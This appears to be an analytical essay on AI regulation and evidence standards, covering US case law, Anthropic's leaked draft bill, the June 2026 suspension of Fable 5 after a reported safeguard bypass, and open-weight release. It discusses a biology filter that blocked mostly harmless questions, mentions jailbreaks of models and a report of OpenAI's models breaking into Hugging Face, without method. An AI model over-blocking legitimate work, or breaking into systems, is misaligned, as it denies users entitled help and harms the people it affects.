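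Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. The companies that a law would regulate hold much of it and choose what to publish. They also have a legal reason not to look closely. The paper quotes advice from a legal website warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help an opposing lawyer. If a government won't act until someone documents a danger, companies benefit from not documenting it.

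Casper and his co-authors propose treating two kinds of rule differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that ignorance about risk can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found only one fully in place in the United States, a government institute for AI. SB 53 has since required several of the others from large developers in California.

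They also make two weaker arguments. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's, and quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should wait. The comparison is weak because the Surgeon General had already concluded by then that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas the evidence on AI and biological attacks is thin. They also point out that five of the 17 researchers who signed the 2024 proposal had industry ties that it did not disclose, which is a fair complaint but does not make the proposal wrong.

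The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also favoured a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and his co-authors complain that the proposal gave regulators no particular role in these. Neither group defends banning a model's release because of an unvalidated score. Defenders of restrictions can sometimes use *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* as a general case against waiting, but it mainly argues for disclosure and reporting. It does little to rebut step 3 for measures that keep a model off the market.

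### What American courts require

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires American courts to set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". Judges have spent decades working out how to apply this standard when the science is unsettled, so their answers are directly relevant to step 3.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the federal government ordered manufacturers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts. Its road safety agency dropped the requirement in 1981, because manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all cars and drivers could easily detach them. The Supreme Court found the agency's decision arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone and had given too little reason for thinking that most people would detach the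 belts.

Under the Court's general test, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. The justices accepted that data often do not settle a question and that an agency must then use its judgement. But the agency must explain why the uncertainty supports its choice, and citing uncertainty alone is not enough.

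Suppose a federal agency restricted every model that scored above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Under *State Farm*, the agency would have to explain why it chose that line, address Active Site's finding that models gave novices no large gain in the laboratory, and consider alternatives such as screening DNA orders, but it would not have to prove that the score predicts attacks. If it ignored Active Site's finding, it would probably lose in court. Regulations under the FRONTIER Act would presumably face this kind of review, since the bill requires officials to follow ordinary federal rulemaking procedure.

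*State Farm* also counts against some critics, because the Court struck down an agency's decision to deregulate. An agency that lifted a restriction on AI models without addressing the evidence of danger could lose on the same ground.

The Court was more lenient towards scientific forecasts in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which it decided the same month. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no harmful radiation into the environment. No permanent store existed, so nobody could test this assumption. The Court upheld it, partly because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainties. The justices wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

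Defenders of AI restrictions can rely on this deference, with some care. The commission was predicting safety rather than danger, so deference helped an agency that wanted to let nuclear plants operate. Deference also covers only questions within an agency's expertise. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what the words of a statute mean. A judge would therefore decide what counts as an "unreasonable risk" but would still defer to an agency on what a model can do.

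A more recent case, *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), comes closest to rejecting step 3 outright. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on media ownership, and opponents objected that it had poor data on how the change would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Court unanimously upheld the change. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act generally does not require agencies to conduct or commission their own studies, and that a reasonable prediction from the evidence they have can be enough.

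The critics' best precedent is the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The federal workplace safety agency had cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. Its evidence of harm came mainly from workers exposed to far higher levels, and it assumed that no level was safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that the agency first had to show that the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk.

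Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and that an agency could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. In 1987 the agency reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time supported by a numerical risk assessment.

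The "more likely than not" standard applied to the existence of a significant risk, not to the harm itself, and Stevens thought that a risk of one in a thousand could be significant. A regulator who could reliably show a 7% chance of catastrophe, the figure in the worked example, would therefore meet the standard comfortably. But it would be hard to show this reliably. The benzene agency had death records from heavily exposed workers and had to extrapolate to lower exposures, whereas an AI regulator would have no comparable record to extrapolate from.

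The Benzene ruling interpreted one workplace safety statute and does not bind every agency. Legislatures have much more freedom than agencies to regulate without evidence. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Under that standard, a court would be very unlikely to strike down a statutory compute threshold merely because nobody had validated it.

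The Defense Department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company sued, calling the designation arbitrary and capricious, among other things, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*. In the one recent ruling on the government's treatment of an AI company, a federal judge in California found that the designation rested on no credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports. The designation did not restrict the release of a model and involved no test score, so the ruling did not concern a weak proxy. In June 2026 the administration also blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's top models, which Frazier (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, treated as another case of arbitrary power.

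### Whether model weights are speech

All of these standards become stricter if a restriction limits speech, but whether publishing model weights counts as speech is unsettled. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that, either way, any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections.

The nearest precedents concern encryption software. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to publish it abroad. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote and nobody can read for their meaning, so it is hard to say who expresses what by publishing them. But researchers do publish weights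 for other researchers to study.

If model weights are speech, the law comes close to requiring the evidence that critics demand. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. The state relied on psychological studies that used proxies for violence. In one of them, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The Court wrote that California bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". A lawyer for an open-weight developer would certainly compare those studies to a written virology test, although the virology test is a more plausible measure of danger than a word-completion task.

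The Court applied its strictest standard in *Brown* because the law singled out games for their content. It uses a looser standard for rules that ignore content, though under *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) the government must still show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural". A threshold based on an AI model's knowledge of virology arguably targets content, so courts might review it more strictly than a compute threshold, even though compute is the cruder proxy.

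Courts also defer more to the government on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress bar people from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. The justices did not require detailed proof that such help would lead to violence. A rule against publishing weights that help people make biological weapons would fall somewhere between that case and *Brown*.

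### Markers that are "reasonably likely" to predict

Drug regulators treat some plausible but unproven measurements as neither validated nor arbitrary. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts blood pressure as a validated stand-in for strokes, so a company can get approval for a new drug by showing that it lowers blood pressure.

Since 1992 the agency has also been able to approve treatments for serious diseases based on a drug's effect on a weaker kind of marker, one that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. In cancer, the marker is often tumour shrinkage. The company usually has to run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

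A plausible mechanism does not make such a marker safe to rely on. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats died more often. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. Confirmation can also take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

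A virology score could have a similar status. A model that scores well could help someone find out why an experiment failed, and Active Site's trial pointed to a modest gain for novices in the laboratory. The score is therefore reasonably likely to predict some help, but the case that it predicts significant help, which developers' thresholds require, is much weaker.

If the score were treated this way, the developer or regulator would have to state what gain it is supposed to predict, start a trial, and lift the restriction by a fixed date unless the trial supported it. The regular laboratory trials that Righetti proposed for METR could be used for this. One trial that failed to show the predicted gain would not necessarily discredit a marker because, as he points out, other people may take months to build tools that make a model more useful than it was to the participants.

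The comparison is limited in ways that mostly favour the critics. Drug regulators use a marker to allow a product that is otherwise forbidden, while an AI regulator would use one to restrict a product that is otherwise allowed. A drug company also has a strong reason to run the confirming trial, because it can lose its approval if it doesn't. A regulator that has already restricted a model has no such reason, so it might never run the trial if the restriction has no expiry date. Researchers also couldn't count attacks in a laboratory trial the way they count strokes and deaths in drug trials.

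### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for the government to have legal authority to block dangerous models, with rules designed to prevent overreach. The draft shows how Anthropic would balance the two.

Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department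 within 72 hours. The department would then take its evidence to a federal court in the District of Columbia, and no other agency could suspend a model (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*).

These triggers are harms rather than hazard proxies, and nothing in the reported terms would let officials block a model because of a test score alone. But the Commerce Department would still need evidence that the harm was coming, and for a new model most of that evidence would be test scores. Lawyers would then argue in court over whether a virology score indicates danger, with the department's side citing the score and the developer's side citing the laboratory trial.

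Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that under the draft the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. This is the opposite of the approach in *Baltimore Gas*. A judge with no scientific training would have to decide independently on matters that specialists dispute. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

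In the worked example, the judge would have to count the 1 unit lost to a restriction but not the 20 units it might save. This slightly overstates the problem with the draft, because the judge would reach that stage only after finding a risk of mass casualties or huge damage. The omission would still matter in a close case. Judges considering an emergency order normally weigh the harm on both sides.

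The word "imminent" may be a greater obstacle. Someone who used a new model to prepare a biological attack might need months, so the harm would not be imminent in the ordinary sense on the day of release. The FRONTIER Act has the same figures for casualties and damage, but it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a risk can be present long before any harm occurs.

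After the draft bill leaked, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended it in a statement that *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said it needed protection against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He compared the procedure to emergency orders for workplace and chemical hazards. He also accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the casualty and damage thresholds, which came from California law.

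Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that officials should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. He argued that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. He also noted that the workplace law Cimino had in mind lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice.

Free-speech law suggests a compromise between them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that a censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, but may hold a film back for a short, fixed period while the court decides. A similar AI law could let officials delay a release for a few weeks based on an unvalidated score, then require them to produce better evidence. A short delay restricts a developer much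 less than a ban, so weaker evidence can justify it. It would be most useful before a developer publishes weights, since no court could recall them afterwards.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would rely more on the evaluators. Under their bill, evaluators would need a federal licence, and an official would first have to find their proposed benchmarks and methods adequate. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. If an evaluator found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. That article supports the bill and defends licensing private evaluators, instead of having the government run the tests, on the grounds that "the tests don’t exist yet".

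Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with five principles for AI legislation, in which he wrote that nobody can reduce the risks of AI "to precisely zero". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) connects the essay with the Democrats' coming control of Congress.

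## Restrictions on open-weight and commercial releases

Months before Anthropic's draft bill leaked, the federal government had forced two of the company's models off the market under an export-control law. Developers also restrict their own models, usually in milder ways. The measures in use or under discussion place very different burdens on users:

| Measure | Example | What users lose | Can the decision be reversed? |
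|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a public service | Claude Fable 5's biology filter | The best model's answers to some questions | Yes, by adjusting the filter |
| Access for vetted users only | Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model, unless they qualify | Yes, by admitting more users |
| Withdrawal of a product | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | A tool they already rely on | Yes, though the interruption has a cost |
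| Bar on publishing weights | None in force in the United States | Any use that requires their own copy | Yes, but nobody can recall weights once they are public |

A filter that sends some questions to a weaker model has little effect on most users, so a plausible but unvalidated test may be enough to justify it. Limiting access to vetted users shuts most people out, so it needs a better reason. Withdrawing a product needs even stronger evidence, because people have built their work around it. In an emergency, though, officials might reasonably act first and prove their case soon afterwards.

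A ban on publishing a model's weights is the hardest restriction to judge. It prevents uses that a hosted service can't fully replace, such as running the model on confidential records without sending them to another company, and this is a reason to require strong evidence before imposing it. But weights can't be recalled once published, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

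Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

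Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official gave a different reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying the department acted because another company claimed to have got around the safeguards. That company was Amazon, whose researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

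Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does such assessments. The evaluation's findings appear not to be public.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It argued that other public models could do the same things, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by frontier developers. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could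 produce the most serious output in Amazon's report.

In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. FOX Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities, which Anthropic denies. Officials also felt the company had dismissed their first warnings. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

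The government's best argument is that officials could not know that evening whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed completely. Anthropic had itself held back an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from the more dangerous product. If the safeguards had failed, millions of people would have had those abilities while officials investigated.

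Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" two weeks after the order, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

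### How arbitrary the directive was

Officials had a reason to act, so the directive was not arbitrary in the plainest sense. But the reason given in the letter fits poorly with what followed. The department lifted the controls soon after Anthropic blocked one bypass, even though blocking it would hardly stop a foreign intelligence service from using the models. The bypass was probably the main concern.

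People who call compute thresholds arbitrary often mean that the thresholds could have been set elsewhere, but in this case no rule stated how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find bypasses in any model, and it could not have predicted which one would lead to a shutdown.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would have scored low on the first criterion.

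The public evidence was also too thin to justify a shutdown of nearly three weeks for a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A bypass is itself a hazard proxy. It shows that the safeguards can fail, but the danger depends on what a user can then get from the model. Anthropic ran its own tests and wanted its product restored, but it named the models it compared, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Officials may have had better evidence that they kept secret. A pause of a few days while CAISI checked the report would have been much easier to defend.

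Whether the order was arbitrary in the legal sense depends on whether the department gave adequate reasons. A letter without specifics would have fared badly under *State Farm*, but a court might never have applied that standard, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers. Export-control experts told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, and that the regulations don't cover remote access to a model. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) describes the order as a significant new use of export controls on AI.

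The episode supports the critics' complaint that restrictions are arbitrary, but not their explanation, because no test score or compute threshold triggered the directive. Anthropic could have checked its model against a published threshold, even an unvalidated one, and officials would have had a specific standard to justify. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks similarly objected to making major policies through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

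That discretion remains. A June 2 executive order had directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the framework.

### What false alarms cost biologists

Fable 5's biology filter is a milder restriction, but it has lasted longer. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that at launch it had intentionally blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Its alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it refined the filter. AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

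The filter rerouted 85% fewer questions after the August change. If it still catches what it should, about 85% of the questions it rerouted before were false alarms by Anthropic's later standard. Many of the questions it now allows are about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology.

The updated filter mainly burdens specialists. It still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Useful and dangerous work often overlap in these fields. The company's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

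False alarms are hard to avoid when nearly all users are innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million biology questions include 100 from people planning harm, and that a filter catches 95 of the harmful questions and wrongly reroutes 1% of the innocent ones. It would reroute about 10,000 innocent questions, more than 100 for every harmful one it caught. The filter might still be worthwhile, because Opus 5 answers the rerouted questions and users lose only the difference between the two models' answers.

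Nobody seems to have measured that difference in lost or delayed research. Anthropic has reason to think it is large, since it believes AI can do the most good in biology and medicine. The evidence of danger is also incomplete. Anthropic reports, based on its capability assessments, that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of Fable 5 with human participants.

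Vetted access could reduce the burden of these restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a programme that lets life scientists apply for fuller biology abilities. But access has been slow to reach ordinary laboratories. When Anthropic expanded its support for academic and nonprofit scientists, it kept those in biology and chemistry on its Opus-class models and had only begun to enrol people in a separate programme for Mythos-class models.

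### The test of marginal risk

A developer that publishes weights cannot filter questions on other people's machines. The dispute about open models has therefore been mostly about whether publishing them adds any danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for finding out:

1. Specify the misuse and who would commit it.
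2. Estimate how much of it happens without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and other tools.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) proposes a framework for assessing how much risk open models add beyond existing technology. It finds that most earlier studies of misuse left out some of the framework's steps. From two case studies of its own, it concludes that open models at the time added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. The framework can therefore count against open models, although critics of restrictions cite it more often.

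The framework does not determine whether to allow publication when the evidence in step 4 is missing. Someone who thinks the regulator has the burden of proof will allow it, but someone who thinks the developer does will not.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, faced this problem in a July 2024 report to President Biden. It considered three options: restricting the publication of powerful models' weights, promoting it, or monitoring the risks while building the ability to act. The NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future.

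In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule covering the weights of the largest AI models, those trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

### Using test scores to approve a release

Developers can also use test scores to justify publishing a model. In September 2025, Meta published the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code. In a preparedness report, Meta's researchers compared it with existing open models on tests relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. Meta released the model based on their conclusion that it posed no frontier risks beyond those already present.

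A comparison like Meta's can use a less informative test than a capability threshold can, because nobody has to know which scores are dangerous. It assumes only that a higher-scoring model is usually at least as dangerous as a lower-scoring one. If a new model scores no higher than models people can already download, publishing it probably adds little danger, even if nobody knows how dangerous any of them is. Critics who say the scores mean nothing would also have to give up this argument for release.

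The comparison can still miss who can use a model and how they can change it. A small model that matches a large one's scores will run on cheaper hardware, so more people can use it privately. Users can also train published weights further, which may make the model more capable. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested for this by fine-tuning the larger one to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model remained weaker than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High capability threshold, but the researchers found that it might slightly exceed existing open models in biology.

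Small additions also accumulate. If each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the best one before it, ten releases raise the danger by about 63% (1.05^10), although no developer has added more than 5%. Comparing releases with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 tools, would measure the total increase but not what the latest release adds. A regulator would need both comparisons to judge each release and track the overall trend.

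### Open weights after Kimi K3

The Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again considering what would amount to bans on Chinese open models.

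Some of the proposed measures were unrelated to test scores. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms for covert, large-scale distillation of American models, which he treated as theft. The argument about hazard proxies does not apply to these sanctions, because penalizing theft requires evidence of copying.

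Opponents of restrictions have good evidence that open models are useful. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, points to lower AI costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Independent researchers used DeepSeek's R1, a model close to the frontier, for safety experiments. According to an industry letter, closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, in ways that outsiders can't detect (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

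These benefits are a strong argument against restricting open models as a class, but a weaker one for publishing a particular model with unusual abilities, because most companies that want cheap AI could use another model. The risk of breaches is also a limited argument for publishing such a model, because someone might steal its weights if it stayed closed, but publishing them would give them to everyone.

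An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow Chinese progress and would send users around the world to Chinese models. This is persuasive for American models that are no more capable than the Chinese ones, but less so for a model well ahead of them, because users would have no equivalent to switch to.

The main worries about open weights are that nobody can recall them and that users can remove the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives both as reasons why existing rules are inadequate, but also credits open models with enabling research and broadening access. It calls for an approach between fully open and fully closed release. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) notes that testers have found Chinese models much easier to jailbreak than American ones.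 This matters more for a company that runs a Chinese model as a service than for a determined attacker, who can remove the safeguards anyway.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares these worries but opposes a ban. In a post on open-weight models (Anthropic, 2026), he argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* adds that a ban on files anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce. Such a ban would therefore impose most of the burdens of a restriction but provide little protection, even if there were good evidence that the models are dangerous.

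Amodei disagrees with the industry letter about who benefits from wide access. He thinks attackers might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defenders would need years to produce and distribute protection. He presents this as a worry for testing to resolve. This possible delay is why the benefits of open models for computer security, where defenders can fix a flaw in days, may not carry over to biology.

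### When it pays to wait

Because publication is permanent, a developer may do better to wait even when publishing looks worthwhile on average. Suppose an open model would bring 1 unit of benefit a month for three years, but has a 5% chance of also causing 10 units of harm a month. The expected harm is 0.5 units a month, which leaves an expected net benefit of 0.5. Publishing immediately is worth 18 units (36 × 0.5), and never publishing is worth nothing.

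If the developer waits three months and learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, it publishes only if the model is harmless. Waiting is therefore worth about 31 units (0.95 × 33), which is much better than publishing immediately or banning the model permanently.

But if the developer learns nothing in those three months, waiting is worth only 16.5 units (33 × 0.5), less than publishing immediately. In this example, waiting is worthwhile if the delay has at least a one-in-ten chance of exposing a dangerous model. Three months without a biological attack would offer a far lower chance, since even three years without one provide almost no information. A serious attempt to bring out the model's worst abilities by fine-tuning might reach the one-in-ten threshold.

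It is therefore hard to justify a delay with no planned test on the grounds that releasing weights can't be undone. The case for waiting is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it after learning that it is dangerous. The calculation also assumes that nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

### The gap between open and closed models

How likely that is depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier. The gap also varies by ability. In July, Epoch AI judged that no open model yet matched the best closed ones at hacking, although Kimi K3 was close on general benchmarks.

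A small gap between closed and open models partly supports the critics. If an open model with the same abilities will appear in six months, restricting a closed model protects people for only about that long. Stopping one American developer from publishing weights would also achieve little if a Chinese developer is about to publish a similar model.

But a small gap also means that the open models are more dangerous. If a closed model does need strict safeguards, an open one that catches up with it will have the same abilities without lasting safeguards. Defenders of restrictions can reply that six months is still useful if software companies use it to fix flaws the closed model has found. In biology, six months would help much less if Amodei is right that defences take years.

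If the gap between open and closed models were large, these points would be reversed. Publishing a frontier model's weights would add a lot of danger because nothing comparable would be available to download, and restricting the model would protect people for longer. Publishing a model at the level of existing open ones would still add little danger. When judging a single release, it is therefore more useful to compare that model with the best open model that has the same ability than to compare open and closed models in general.

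### Proposals in Washington

The administration has so far left open models alone. Its August framework lets developers submit closed models for government review but excludes open ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exclusion makes some practical sense in the case of Chinese developers, who are unlikely to volunteer. But it also means officials review models that their makers can still withdraw or add safeguards to, while models that can't be recalled after release go unreviewed.

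Several proposals in Congress would go further. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that one House bill, introduced after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A shutdown power could work on a hosted model, but not on weights that people have already downloaded.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that companies could challenge a decision in federal court, and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The bill would cover only the most capable models, so an open model might be exempt until its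 abilities reached that level, which is when blocking it before publication would matter most.

Amodei and the first Just Security essay both call for testing open and closed models alike. The essay would require models to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control for access to the American market. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. Equal testing answers the charge of discrimination against open developers, although a failing score would still hurt them more than closed developers. Equal testing does not resolve the validity problem, because someone still has to decide what score counts as passing.

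Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. Export controls could reduce some of the risk without China's agreement. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that these controls can still help after developers lose control of their weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Amodei prefers to target the supply of advanced chips, which China needs to train the strongest models.

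A bill that was advancing in Congress in September would take the milder approach of promoting American open models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Users could still choose the Chinese models, so uncertain evidence is easier to accept for this bill than for a ban, provided the government describes the risks accurately.

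AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation without fear of prosecution for collusion. The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring each company, in return for this protection, to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The institute argues that developers often choose Chinese models because American open releases are irregular and hard to plan around.

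This would reward publication instead of only punishing mistakes, and it would give users an American alternative if the government restricted Chinese models. The evaluators could begin with the comparison Meta used and approve any model no more capable in dangerous areas than open models already in circulation. They would then not have to decide what score is dangerous. But the companies would also want to publish models better than the Chinese ones, since few people would switch otherwise. For those models, the evaluators would need a way to judge how much added ability is too much.

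## Evidence on regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Whoever sets the limit on AI capabilities also influences which companies can sell their models, and critics suspect that the leading developers want that influence for themselves. They argue that hazard proxies are vague enough for the firms that design the tests to shape the rules, and that the cost of complying then shuts out rivals.

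### Benefit, intent and bad rules

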